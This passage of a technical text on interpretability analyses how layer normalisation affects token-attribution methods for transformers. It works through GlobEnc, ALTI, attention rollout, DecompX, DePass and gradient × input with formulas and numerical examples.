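Still, the gain is much more likely to be the cause. For centring alone to shorten the context vector by a fifth and leave the token's own part unchanged, about 35% of the context vector's squared length would have to lie along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. This is possible if the features share a large offset, but the study gives no evidence of one.

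### A few features with extreme gains

A BERT layer has two normalisations, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. The mixing ratio describes the vector after the first. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) found in *GlobEnc* that stopping the analysis there can be misleading. They fine-tuned BERT on three classification tasks and ranked the input tokens by importance, using contribution norms combined over all layers. They compared this ranking with one from gradient × input, which multiplies each input feature by the gradient of the output score.

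On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, the rank correlation was 0.73 with normalisation left out. Adding only the first normalisation reduced it to $-0.21$, and adding both raised it to 0.77. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, and the first normalisation had a similar effect in comparisons within single layers.

The gains may explain this. Among features whose gain lies at least three standard deviations from the average, Modarressi and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the gains of the two normalisations. They speculate that the two partly cancel. Gradient × input is an attribution method that makes errors too, so a high correlation with it doesn't establish faithfulness. But the change from 0.73 to $-0.21$ shows that one set of gains can overturn a ranking based on norms. It also limits what one can conclude from the 18.8% for BERT-base, which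 Kobayashi and his co-authors measured between the two normalisations.

GlobEnc left out the contribution of the feed-forward network. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) added it in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. The vector that enters the network already contains contributions from many tokens, and the network can enlarge some and shrink others. For each text, they made a table of contribution norms for every pair of tokens, before and after each component. They measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two tables, so 0 means the order of the contributions stayed the same.

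Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network changed the tables by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalisation changed them more, by 0.27 and 0.38 respectively, and much of its change reversed the feed-forward network's. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the tables from before the feed-forward network differed much less from those after the next normalisation than from those between the two steps.

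They traced the reversal to a few features. The feed-forward network produces very large values in some features, and the gain of the next normalisation tends to be small in those features. In the layers where the feed-forward network had a large effect, the correlation between a feature's gain and its average absolute value in the network's output ranged from $-0.45$ to $-0.78$ in the BERT models and from $-0.22$ to $-0.59$ in GPT-2. In RoBERTa this correlation was close to zero in some layers, although the rank correlation was stronger, between $-0.46$ and $-0.56$ in RoBERTa-large.

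Ignoring the 1% of features with the lowest gains, about eight of the 768 in BERT-base, reduced the measured effect of the feed-forward network from 0.21 to 0.09. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

The paper interprets this as redundancy, in which normalisation mostly removes the change that the feed-forward network makes to how tokens mix. The choice of measure may account for part of the result. A norm squares every feature, so a few very large values can determine the order of the contributions until the gain shrinks them. In a post-norm model such as BERT, the large effect is measured on the vector between the feed-forward network and the normalisation, which no other component uses directly.

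In a pre-norm model such as GPT-2, the gain acts only on the copy that enters the next sub-layer, so the large values stay in the residual stream, where a later sub-layer with different gains can use them. Kobayashi and his co-authors measured GPT-2 after the normalisation that precedes the next attention sub-layer, so their result describes the input to that sub-layer.

### Four ways to treat the shift

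The simplest choice is to leave out the shift $\beta$, as the 2021 mixing study and GlobEnc do. This removes only the shift of the normalisation being analysed. In a post-norm model, $x_i$ already contains the shift of the previous normalisation, so the mixing ratio includes it as information that token $i$ has preserved.

The bias in each attention head also affects the ratio, because the 2021 method divides it among tokens by attention weight. Since about 97% of the weight goes to other tokens on average, nearly all of this bias counts as context. Nobody has reported how much these constants raise or lower the ratio.

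An analyst can instead treat the constants as a separate contributor, as the 2023 feed-forward study does. If $b$ is the constant part of the attention output, the normalised vector is the sum of the tokens' contributions and the term $g_y(b) + \beta$. Layer normalisation centres $b$, divides it by the scale and applies the gain, as it does for any other part, so $g_y(b)$ varies with the text because the scale does, while $\beta$ is fixed. The next component receives the whole term as an additional input. The token contributions add up to the output only when this term is included.

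To make them add up, one can share the constants among the tokens. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, a method that carries contribution vectors through a whole classifier, use a rule called AbsDot. Let $z_k$ be the contribution vector of input $k$ before any sharing, and let $b$ now be any constant vector that the model adds. Input $k$ receives $\omega_k b$, where

$$\omega_k = \frac{\lvert b \cdot z_k\rvert}{\sum_j \lvert b \cdot z_j\rvert}$$

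At a normalisation, $b$ is the shift $\beta$ and $z_k$ is $g_y(y_k)$. The weights $\omega_k$ are never negative and sum to 1, so the inputs' shares add up to the model's output. Read literally, the paper's formula for the normalisation step would add the whole shift once per token because it omits $\omega_k$, but according to a footnote the weighting applies there too.

Modarressi and colleagues reason that a bias affects a contribution vector most when the vector is long and lies along the same line as the bias. Cosine similarity alone would ignore length and could assign part of the bias to padding tokens that contribute almost nothing. They chose the rule after preliminary experiments, not by deriving it, and acknowledge that others are possible.

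AbsDot also lacks an attractive property of the fixed-scale split, in which a group's share is always the sum of its members' shares. In the example with gain $(2, 1, 1, 0.5)$, let the shift be $\beta = (0, 1, 0, 1)$. The dot products with $\beta$ are $-0.671$ for $y_a$ and $0.447$ for $y_b$, so $y_a$ receives 60% of the shift and $y_b$ 40%. If an analyst divides $y_b$ into $(0, 2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, -2)$, the dot products of the two parts are $0.559$ and $-0.112$. Their absolute values sum to $0.671$ rather than $0.447$, so the share of $y_a$ falls to 50%.

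Dropping the absolute value would restore additivity, but the weights would be 3 for $y_a$ and $-2$ for $y_b$. If the dot products summed to zero, the rule would divide by zero.

The remaining option is to fold the shift into the next linear layer, so that it no longer appears at the normalisation at all.

### Folding the parameters into the next layer

Suppose the next layer multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $c$. Writing out the normalisation gives

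$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(y) + c = W\Bigl(\frac{\Gamma C y}{s(y)} + \beta\Bigr) + c = W'\,\frac{C y}{s(y)} + c'$$

$$W' = W\Gamma, \qquad c' = c + W\beta$$

A network that stores $W'$ and $c'$ and normalises without gain or shift computes exactly the same function.

In a pre-norm model, folding works everywhere because each normalised vector goes only to linear maps. Post-norm models also send the vector along the residual connection. The shift can still be folded by adding $W\beta$ to the bias inside the next sub-layer and $\beta$ to the bias at that sub-layer's end, where the residual connection joins. The gain can't be folded because it would also have to multiply the residual vector, which a bias can't do. The exception is the last normalisation of a BERT classifier. The classifier's linear layer takes only the final vector of one special token, so both parameters fold into that layer.

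Folding the gain into the next matrix doesn't change each part's contribution to that layer's output, because $W g_y(y_j) = W' C y_j / s(y)$. It does change the norms measured right after the normalisation. In the worked example, $y_b$ has 27% of the summed norms when the gain is in the normalisation and 45% when it is in the next matrix. Both networks give the same output for every input, so the difference comes only from how the network stores the product $W\Gamma$.

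This is a serious objection to comparing norms at that point in a pre-norm model. Measuring the contributions after the next matrix or projecting them onto an output direction avoids it. The objection is weaker for the mixing ratio in BERT, because there the gain also sets the size of the vector that the residual connection carries forward.

We can check the shift in a similar way, because any treatment that describes the model's computation should give the same answer before and after folding. Suppose the gain is still $(2, 1, 1, 0.5)$ and the shift is still $(0, 1, 0, 1)$, and the next layer uses only the second feature ($W = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $c = 0$). The output is 1.447, to which the two parts contribute $-0.447$ and $0.894$ and the shift contributes 1.

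| Treatment of the shift | $y_a$ and $y_b$ before folding | $y_a$ and $y_b$ after folding |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | $-0.447$ and $0.894$ | $-0.447$ and $0.894$ |
| Keep it as a third contributor of 1 | $-0.447$ and $0.894$ | $-0.447$ and $0.894$ |
| Share it equally | $0.053$ and $1.394$ | $0.053$ and $1.394$ |
| Share it by AbsDot | $0.153$ and $1.294$ | $-0.114$ and $1.561$ |

AbsDot fails the test. Before folding, it compares the shift with the four-feature contribution vectors and gives 60% of it to $y_a$. After folding, it compares the single number $c' = 1$ with the contributions to the score, whose absolute values are in the ratio 1 to 2, so $y_a$ gets a third. In general, the weights depend on $\beta \cdot z_k$ before folding and, with $c = 0$, on $W\beta \cdot W z_k$ after it. The two agree for every set of vectors only if $W$ preserves all angles and stretches all lengths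 equally, and there is no reason to expect a trained matrix to do either.

Here the difference changes the sign of $y_a$'s share. Modarressi and colleagues kept the biases because the biases fix the zero point, which determines the sign, and so whether a token appears to count for or against a prediction. In their tests, including the biases affected faithfulness scores only slightly, and in the example they show, it did not change the order of the tokens. With AbsDot, the zero point can depend on whether someone has folded the shift, even though folding does not change what the model computes.

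Equal sharing passes because it uses the same weights for $\beta$ and $c$, and folding does not change those weights. More generally, any rule passes if it uses one set of weights for both constants and calculates the weights only from the vectors that enter the normalisation. Equal sharing has the older problem that a part's share depends on how finely the analyst has divided the rest, and it too makes $y_a$ positive here. Leaving out the shift also passes, provided that the analyst leaves out $c$ as well, because the two cannot be separated after folding.

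Keeping the constants as a separate contributor passes without requiring either condition, and the full sum still equals the output. The sign of a token's share then depends only on that token's own term, $W g_y(y_j)$. For most purposes this is the safest of the four treatments, though it leaves one term that isn't attributed to any token.

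## Carrying contributions through many layers

The fixed-scale split divides a normalised vector among the vectors that entered the normalisation. In the first layer, each of those vectors belongs to one input token. In later layers, the vector $x_j$ at position $j$ mixes information from every token that position $j$ has attended to, so its contribution can't be assigned to a single token. To attribute a prediction to the original tokens, an analyst has to combine the splits from all the layers.

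One way to carry contributions through many layers is to reduce each layer to a table with one score for each pair of tokens, then multiply the tables. The other is to keep the contribution vectors and pass them through the network's operations one after another.

### Attention rollout

Researchers first multiplied tables of attention weights. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the procedure under the name attention rollout. Let $A^{\ell}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads, so that row $i$ shows how position $i$ spreads its attention over the tokens. These weights ignore the residual connection, so rollout adds the identity matrix $I$ and gives the two equal weight:

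$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R^{\ell} = \hat{A}^{\ell}\,\hat{A}^{\ell-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

Rollout computes entry $R^{\ell}_{ij}$ by multiplying the weights along each path from input token $j$ to position $i$ and adding up the products. With three tokens and two layers, for example, the first token's share of its own final vector is $\hat{A}^2_{11}\hat{A}^1_{11} + \hat{A}^2_{12}\hat{A}^1_{21} + \hat{A}^2_{13}\hat{A}^1_{31}$.

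The equal weighting is a poor assumption for BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) measured an average context share of 18.8% in BERT-base, compared with 48.6% under the equal weighting. The difference compounds over layers. If all 12 layers mixed at the average rate, the path that stays at one position throughout would have a weight of about 8% using the measured share and 0.03% using the assumed one.

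Rollout also leaves out value vectors, normalisation and the feed-forward network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout's output as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's hidden vectors change.

### Building the tables from contribution vectors

GlobEnc and ALTI keep the multiplication but replace the attention weights with scores based on the fixed-scale split. This also removes the need to guess the weight of the residual connection, because the split includes it.

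GlobEnc, Modarressi and colleagues' 2022 method, follows a BERT layer through both of its normalisations. It starts with the contribution vectors $\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow j}$ after the first normalisation. The feed-forward network then adds its output, so the second normalisation receives $u_i = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{x}_i)$. Since the feed-forward network is non-linear, GlobEnc does not divide its output among the tokens. It passes on only what travels along the residual connection, and the score is the norm

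$$c_{ij} = \bigl\lVert g_{u_i}(\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow j}) \bigr\rVert$$

Modarressi and colleagues note that the feed-forward network still has some influence, because its output helps determine the scale $s(u_i)$. The same scale divides every contribution to position $i$, so it can change the size of row $i$ of the table relative to other rows, but not the proportions within it. Rescaling each row to sum to 1 removes this effect too.

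GlobEnc therefore mainly adds the second set of gains, which partly offsets the first. Multiplying the tables also matters, since on film reviews the scores from layer 12 alone had a rank correlation of 0.41 with gradient × input, compared with 0.77 for the product of all layers.

ALTI comes from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, which gives two reasons not to use norms as scores. A norm ignores direction, although contribution vectors point in more varied directions than the representations they add up to. It also squares each feature, so a few unusually large features can dominate. ALTI instead measures how close each contribution vector is to the whole output of the attention block:

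$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; \lVert \tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow j}\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; \lVert \tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow k}\rVert_1\bigr)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. A vector equal to the output gets the highest score, and a vector at least as far from the output as the zero vector is gets a score of zero.

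In the earlier example with $y_a = (4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $y_b = (0, 2, 0, -2)$, the output has an absolute sum of 3.578. The contribution of $y_a$ is 1.789 from the output and that of $y_b$ is 2.683, so ALTI gives them 67% and 33%. Norms give 55% and 45%. In the example where $p$ and $q$ cancel, ALTI gives both zero and assigns everything to $r$, whereas norms give $p$ and $q$ a combined 81%.

The distance score can fail when a contribution is too large. If one token contributes exactly $2\tilde{x}_i$ and another contributes $-\tilde{x}_i$, both are too far from the output to get a positive score, so the formula divides zero by zero. This is probably rare in BERT, where the token's own vector makes up most of the output. More often, the cut-off at zero discards contributions that oppose the output, so a score of zero can mean either no effect or a negative one. The distances also depend on the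 biases and the shift, which are part of $\tilde{x}_i$ but do not come from any token.

ALTI stops after the first normalisation and leaves out the feed-forward network. Norm-based scores that stopped there had little or no correlation with gradient × input, but adding the second normalisation to ALTI barely changed its results in deletion tests. This is probably because ALTI does not square the features, so the extreme gains affect its scores less.

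### What is lost when vectors become scores

Both methods reduce a vector of several hundred features to one non-negative number before the next layer acts on it, although that layer may use only some of the features. Suppose it uses only the fourth feature in the worked example, to which $y_b$ contributes twice as much as $y_a$. Both scores still give $y_a$ the larger share in the table used for the multiplication. Later layers cannot correct this, because the table does not record which features each contribution affected.

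Rollout also misses cancellation between paths. Information from one token can reach position $i$ as $v$ through one intermediate position and as $-v$ through another. In the network the two sum to zero, but rollout multiplies and adds non-negative scores, so it counts both.

GlobEnc and ALTI also leave out the classifier at the end of the model, so a token gets the same score for every class. Modarressi and colleagues give an example in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both methods marked the words "or bolted" as important for the predicted label, entailment, although those words mattered for contradiction.

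Ferrando and colleagues describe how criticism of rollout's simple assumptions led researchers to expand the model's output into a full sum over input tokens. This expansion requires carrying the vectors forward through the layers.

### DecompX, step by step

DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues published in 2023, does this for BERT classifiers. At every layer it maintains the decomposition

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

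where $k$ always refers to an original input token. At the start, $x_{i\leftarrow i}$ is the whole embedding of token $i$, and $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is zero for every other token.

Attention comes first. With $W^{(h)}$ for the matrix in head $h$'s map $f^{(h)}$, token $k$'s share of the attention output at position $i$ is

$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}\, W^{(h)} x_{j\leftarrow k}$$

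The sum over $j$ distinguishes this from a single-layer split. It collects token $k$'s share from every position that $i$ attends to, including positions occupied by other tokens. The attention weights keep their observed values.

The residual connection adds $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ to $z_{i\leftarrow k}$. The normalisation then acts on $y_i = x_i + z_i$, and the distributive law gives

$$\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow k} = g_{y_i}\bigl(x_{i\leftarrow k} + z_{i\leftarrow k}\bigr)$$

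plus token $k$'s portion of the shift, which DecompX assigns with its AbsDot rule.

The feed-forward network is harder. Its first matrix produces an input $p = \sum_k p_k$ for each neuron, and the neuron applies a non-linear activation function $f$ to the total. DecompX draws a straight line from the origin to the point $(p, f(p))$ and uses its slope for every token:

$$f(p) = \sum_k \frac{f(p)}{p}\, p_k$$

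Modarressi and colleagues assume that $f(0) = 0$ and that $f$ never decreases as its input grows. BERT's activation function, GELU, violates the second assumption for some negative inputs. They ignore this because GELU's values there are small. The sum is exact even where GELU violates the assumption.

GELU is defined as $f(p) = p\,\Phi(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the slope $f(p)/p$ is $\Phi(p)$, a number between 0 and 1. The neuron multiplies its input $p$ by a factor that depends on $p$, and DecompX holds that factor at its observed value. Layer normalisation has the same structure, with $1/s(y)$ as the factor.

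The separation between tokens has the same weakness. If two tokens send a neuron the inputs $2$ and $-3$, the total is $-1$, the slope is 0.159, and the neuron's output of $-0.159$ divides into $0.317$ and $-0.476$. Without the second token, the output would have been 1.954, so that token lowered it by 2.113, more than four times the size of its share.

The vectors pass through the second matrix, another residual connection and the second normalisation, then enter the next layer. A BERT classifier takes the final vector of one special token and passes it through a layer with an activation function, then through a linear layer. DecompX applies the slope rule to this activation function too. Each token gets a signed score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit.

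### DePass, step by step

*DePass* applies the same idea to pre-norm models of the Llama and Qwen families, which use RMSNorm. It also lets the analyst choose the starting parts, which can be the input tokens, the outputs of attention heads or single neurons, or any other vectors that sum to the representation at some layer.

DePass divides each part by the root mean square of the total and multiplies it by the gain, as in the RMSNorm version of the distributive law. It then applies attention, with the observed weights, to these normalised copies and adds each result to the part it came from in the residual stream.

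The feed-forward network receives a normalised copy in the same way, but *DePass* divides each neuron's output differently. If part $m$ has the dot product $a_m$ with the neuron's input weights, its fraction of the output is

$$\frac{\exp(a_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(a_{m'})}$$

This formula is the softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1. *DePass* acknowledges that the choice is heuristic and justifies it by reporting that it did better than two linear alternatives in token-deletion tests.

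Softmax sharing gives odd results when parts oppose each other. For the neuron with inputs $2$ and $-3$, the first part gets 99.3% of the output, which is $-0.159$. The part that pushed the neuron up therefore gets almost all of the negative value, whereas the slope rule gave it $+0.317$.

The formula also gives a positive fraction to a part that is zero, because $\exp(0) = 1$. In these models a position cannot attend to later tokens, so its parts for those tokens are zero. The formula would still give them some of the neuron's output, unless an implementation excludes them.

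The printed formula for $a_m$ uses the parts before normalisation, although the neuron receives them after it. Under the slope rule, a common divisor would cancel, but the softmax depends on absolute differences, so dividing every part by the scale first would make the fractions more or less even.

The softmax also makes the shares depend on how the analyst groups the parts. *DePass* compares scores for whole words with scores for pieces of words. For a prompt about Catalonia, the pieces "Catal" and "onia" get 6.16 and 1.27, a sum of 7.43. When the two pieces are treated as one part from the start, the word gets 6.38, and every other word's score rises except the start marker's. The two sets of scores have the same total to within rounding. The fixed-scale split and fixed attention weights cannot cause this change, because under both a group's share equals the sum of its members' shares.

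At the end, *DePass* projects each part onto the unembedding vector of the chosen word, using a formula that omits the final normalisation. Restoring the divisor would leave the proportions between parts unchanged, but restoring the gain could change them, because it multiplies each feature by a different number. The parts add up to the model's actual logit only if the divisor and the gain are both included.

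Since the parts are still vectors, one can project them onto any direction. In one case study, the direction represented climate change and came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to find interpretable directions in a model's representations. At the word "change" in a text about climate policy, the activation was 15.7. *DePass* attributed 16.5 to "climate", 0.9 to "relationship", 0.6 to "change" and $-1.9$ to the opening word "In", among others. A rollout table could not provide such scores because it has no signs or directions.

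Another experiment split the representations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 into the part within a subspace that identifies the language of the text and the part perpendicular to it. DePass carried the two parts separately through the remaining layers to the output, although the divisor at every normalisation was computed from their sum. For a question about a mathematician's native language, the perpendicular part gave words such as "Dutch" whether the prompt was in English, French or German, while the language part gave common words of the prompt's language.

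### Which steps are identities

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, describe a related decomposition as exact for virtually all contemporary transformers. "Exact" again means that the parts add up to the model's vector. They use the decomposition to compute next-word probabilities with one token's contribution left out, from a single forward pass. The normalisation scales and attention weights are therefore still the ones computed with that token present.

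The following table separates what the network's equations determine from what the analyst chooses.

| Step | Determined by the network | Chosen by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parts | They must sum to the starting vector | What counts as a part |
| Attention | The matrices act on each part separately | Attention weights stay at their observed values |
| Residual connection | The parts add | Nothing |
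| Normalisation | Centring and gain act on each part separately | The scale stays at its observed value |
| Feed-forward network | The first matrix acts on each part separately | Neuron outputs follow the slope (DecompX) or a softmax (DePass) |
| Biases and shifts | The network adds them once | Which parts receive them |
| Output | The last matrix acts on each part separately | Treatment of the classifier's activation function or the final scale |

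Every choice in the right-hand column preserves the total, so a correct sum cannot show that any of them is a good one.

### Memory and time

Rollout takes little computation. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* gives it as proportional to $Ln^2$ for $n$ tokens and $L$ layers. The same paper proposes attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest possible flow from each token. This takes computation proportional to $L^2n^4$, and because of this, Ferrando and colleagues report, researchers seldom use it.

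Computing better scores for each layer takes little extra time. For 256 film-review sentences, Modarressi and colleagues needed 5 seconds to compute GlobEnc and all the other tables they compared, except the gradient-based ones, which took about 2 hours. Ordinary gradient × input would be much faster than those gradient-based tables, because they require the gradient of every hidden vector with respect to every vector in the layer below.

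Carrying vectors takes more memory than carrying scores, because each pair of tokens needs a whole vector. For BERT-base and a text of 512 tokens, one layer's score table has about 262,000 entries, while the contribution vectors contain about 201 million numbers, or 0.8 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. Memory use grows with the square of the text length. The DecompX paper gives no running times and says that GPT-2 and T5 were not tested because of limited resources.

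*DePass* describes its memory overhead as minimal, but its section on limitations concedes that memory forces an analyst to process fine-grained parts in groups, one after another, which takes longer. Its timings concern the neurons of one feed-forward layer and compare DePass with switching off neurons:

| Model | Neurons | Ablation | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11,008 | 321 s | 7.2 s |
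| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 235 s | 2.9 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 135 s | 2.2 s |

The speed-up is between 44 and 81 times, somewhat less than the paper's stated upper end of "two orders of magnitude". The two procedures also compute different things. Switching off a neuron makes the network recompute all later scales and attention weights, while DePass keeps the original values, which is partly why it is faster.

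### Post-norm and pre-norm recursions

Let $F_i$ be the output of a sub-layer at position $i$, and $F_{i\leftarrow k}$ token $k$'s share of it. Leaving out the constants, one step of the recursion is

$$\text{post-norm: } x_{i\leftarrow k} \leftarrow g_{y_i}\bigl(x_{i\leftarrow k} + F_{i\leftarrow k}\bigr), \quad y_i = x_i + F_i$$

$$\text{pre-norm: } x_{i\leftarrow k} \leftarrow x_{i\leftarrow k} + F_{i\leftarrow k}, \quad F_{i\leftarrow k} \text{ computed from the vectors } g_{x_j}(x_{j\leftarrow k})$$

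In a post-norm model, every contribution passes through every later normalisation, whichever route it takes. The part of an embedding that travels only along the residual connections of an $L$-layer model reaches the end as

$$\frac{1}{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{2L}}\; \Gamma_{2L} C \cdots \Gamma_2 C\, \Gamma_1 C\, x_k$$

where $s_r$ is the observed scale of the $r$-th normalisation and $\Gamma_r$ holds its gains. BERT-base has 12 layers, so the product contains 24 scales. In a pre-norm model with layer normalisation, the same part stays unchanged until the final normalisation and contributes $\Gamma C x_k / s$, with only one scale. A contribution that passes through $p$ sub-layers on its way collects $p + 1$ scales, one at the entrance to each sub-layer and one at the end.

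### Every later scale depends on the inputs

Propagation treats these scales as numbers. To see what this leaves out, write the scale at any normalisation in terms of the contributions that reach it, counting the constants as one more part:

$$s(y_i)^2 = \sum_k \sum_{k'} \mathrm{cov}\bigl(y_{i\leftarrow k},\, y_{i\leftarrow k'}\bigr) + \epsilon$$

Every token that contributes at position $i$ enters this sum, both by itself and paired with each of the others. In later layers, the vectors $y_{i\leftarrow k}$ have already been divided by earlier scales, each with its own double sum. Each normalisation therefore adds another way for a token to affect the output, by changing the divisor applied to all the other tokens' contributions. A fixed-scale attribution omits this effect at every normalisation on a contribution's path.

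These omissions can partly cancel. Suppose the worked example with gain $(2, 1, 1, 0.5)$ in a post-norm model is followed directly by a second normalisation with all gains equal to 1, as if the sub-layer between them added nothing. The two scales are 2.236 and 1.326. Doubling $y_b$ raises the first to 3.317 but lowers the second to 1.008. This makes the share of $y_a$ a third smaller after the first normalisation, but only 11% smaller after the second. The second normalisation makes up for most of the lost length because layer normalisation gives the same output when its whole input shrinks by a common factor.

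In a pre-norm model the reductions can compound instead, because nothing rescales the residual stream between layers. Suppose the stream is again $y_a + y_b$, and a sub-layer adds an output that is small compared with it. Doubling $y_b$ multiplies the contribution of $y_a$ at the sub-layer's input by $2.236/3.317 = 0.674$. If the sub-layer is linear, its output for $y_a$ shrinks by the same factor. The final normalisation divides by nearly the same enlarged scale, which leaves about 45% of the original contribution along this path. The fixed-scale split does not assign the reduction to $y_b$ in either model.

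The scales also affect the attention weights, which a pre-norm model computes from normalised vectors, so a token that changes a scale can change where later positions attend. *DePass* acknowledges that, because it holds these weights fixed, it traces only the information that attention moves and does not explain why attention selects particular positions. Splitting the attention scores would require a term for every pair of parts, which *DePass* leaves to future work.

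## Gradients through normalisation and the rules that replace them

DecompX and DePass hold the scale constant. A gradient does not do so by default, because backpropagation differentiates every operation in the network, including the calculation of the scale. A gradient-based attribution therefore accounts for how each input changes the divisor. This is a disadvantage for gradient × input, the simplest such method, because it makes the attributions at a normalisation cancel almost completely.

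### The Jacobian of layer normalisation

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output feature with respect to every input feature. Write $n = Cy/s(y)$ for the vector after centring and division, before the gain and shift. The scale changes with input feature $k$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial y_k} = \frac{y_k - m(y)}{d\, s(y)} = \frac{n_k}{d}$$

The quotient rule then gives the derivative of $n_i$, and multiplying by the gain gives the full Jacobian:

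$$\frac{\partial n_i}{\partial y_k} = \frac{1}{s}\Bigl(C_{ik} - \frac{n_i n_k}{d}\Bigr), \qquad J = \frac{1}{s}\,\Gamma\Bigl(C - \frac{1}{d}\,n n^{\top}\Bigr)$$

If the scale were constant, the Jacobian would be $\Gamma C/s$, the matrix used in the distributive law. The $nn^{\top}$ term comes entirely from the change in the scale.

Multiplying $J$ by one part $y_j$ of the input gives that part's gradient × input contribution to the normalised vector:

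$$J y_j = g_y(y_j) - \rho_j\, g_y(y), \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(y_j, y)}{s(y)^2}$$

So a part's gradient × input is its fixed-scale share minus $\rho_j$ times the whole output, where $\rho_j$ is the fraction of the variance that the part supplies.

In the worked example with $y_a = (4, 0, 0, 0)$, $y_b = (0, 2, 0, -2)$ and all gains equal to 1, these fractions are $3/5$ and $2/5$, and the output is $(1.342, 0.447, -0.447, -1.342)$. Subtracting three fifths of it from the fixed-scale share of $y_a$, and two fifths from that of $y_b$, leaves

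$$J y_a = (0.537, -0.716, -0.179, 0.358), \qquad J y_b = (-0.537, 0.716, 0.179, -0.358)$$

The two vectors are exact opposites if one ignores $\epsilon$, so they sum to zero instead of to the output.

### Why the attributions cancel

The cancellation follows from the invariance that Ba and colleagues described. Multiplying $y$ by a number $t$ close to 1 does not change the normalised vector $n$, so the derivative of $n$ with respect to $t$ is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at $t = 1$ is $Jy$, the sum of the gradient × input contributions. Because $n$ always lies on a sphere, a small change in the input can only move it along the surface. Gradient × input therefore keeps the component of each share that points along the surface and removes the component that points along $n$, even though the shares were supposed to add up to $n$.

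The gradient is accurate for small changes. Increasing $y_a$ by 1% raises the fourth output feature by about 0.0036, as the value 0.358 predicts. The feature rises because a larger $y_a$ increases the scale, which shrinks the feature's large negative value, even though $y_a$ also contributes $-0.447$ through the mean. However, 0.358 is not the share of the feature's value, $-1.342$, that came from $y_a$.

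When there are only two parts, gradient × input can't rank them, because their scores always have the same size and opposite signs. With more parts it can produce a ranking, but the scores must still sum to zero, whatever the size of the output.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much relevance is left when $\epsilon$ is not ignored. Their Proposition 3.2 concerns the centring and division without the gain and shift. If $R(y_i)$ is the gradient × input relevance of input feature $i$ and $R(n_i)$ that of the normalised feature, then

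$$\sum_i R(y_i) = \Bigl(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[y]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[y]}\Bigr)\sum_i R(n_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[y]}\sum_i R(n_i)$$

The proof treats centring and division separately. Centring is linear and conserves the total relevance, so the division causes all of the loss. In the worked example, the variance is 5 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, so about two millionths of the relevance remains. For half to remain, the variance would have to equal $\epsilon$.

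### What residual connections rescue

If every path ran straight through a normalisation, gradient × input scores would be nearly worthless. Pre-norm models have a way round in the residual stream. Let $x$ stand for the vectors at all token positions together, $x' = x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ for the stream after one sub-layer, and $w'$ for the gradient of the output score with respect to $x'$. The relevance entering the block from below is

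$$x \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = x \cdot w' + \bigl(J_F J_{\mathrm{LN}}\,x\bigr)\cdot w' \approx x \cdot w'$$

where $J_F$ and $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$ are the Jacobians of the sub-layer and of its normalisation. The second term vanishes because $J_{\mathrm{LN}}\,x$ does, and it does so whatever the sub-layer computes. Since $x = x' - F$, the total relevance of the stream falls by $F \cdot w'$. The residual connection saves the relevance of the vector that travels along it, and the relevance assigned to the sub-layer's output disappears.

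This holds for each token separately, because normalisation acts on one position at a time. In a pre-norm model, whatever the first attention sub-layer moves from a token to other positions therefore adds almost nothing to that token's gradient × input score. The score comes from what stays at the token's own position and moves to other positions in later layers.

The final normalisation has no residual connection around it. A logit is a linear function of the normalised vector, so the relevance that reaches the last residual stream sums to almost zero however large the logit is. Following the total down from there through every sub-layer $\ell$ gives

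$$x_0 \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_0} \approx -\sum_{\ell} F_{\ell} \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{\ell+1}}$$

where $x_0$ is the set of embeddings and $x_{\ell+1}$ the stream after sub-layer $\ell$ has added its output $F_\ell$. The total at the input need not be zero, but none of it is a portion of the logit that the network passed down. It is minus the sum of the gradient × activation scores of all the sub-layers, so it tends to be negative when the sub-layers push the logit up.

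This can be misleading. For example, suppose the embedding is $y_a$, one linear sub-layer reads a normalised copy of it and adds $y_b$, and the score is the fourth feature after the final normalisation. The score is $-1.342$, but gradient × input assigns $+0.358$ to the embedding, the model's only input.

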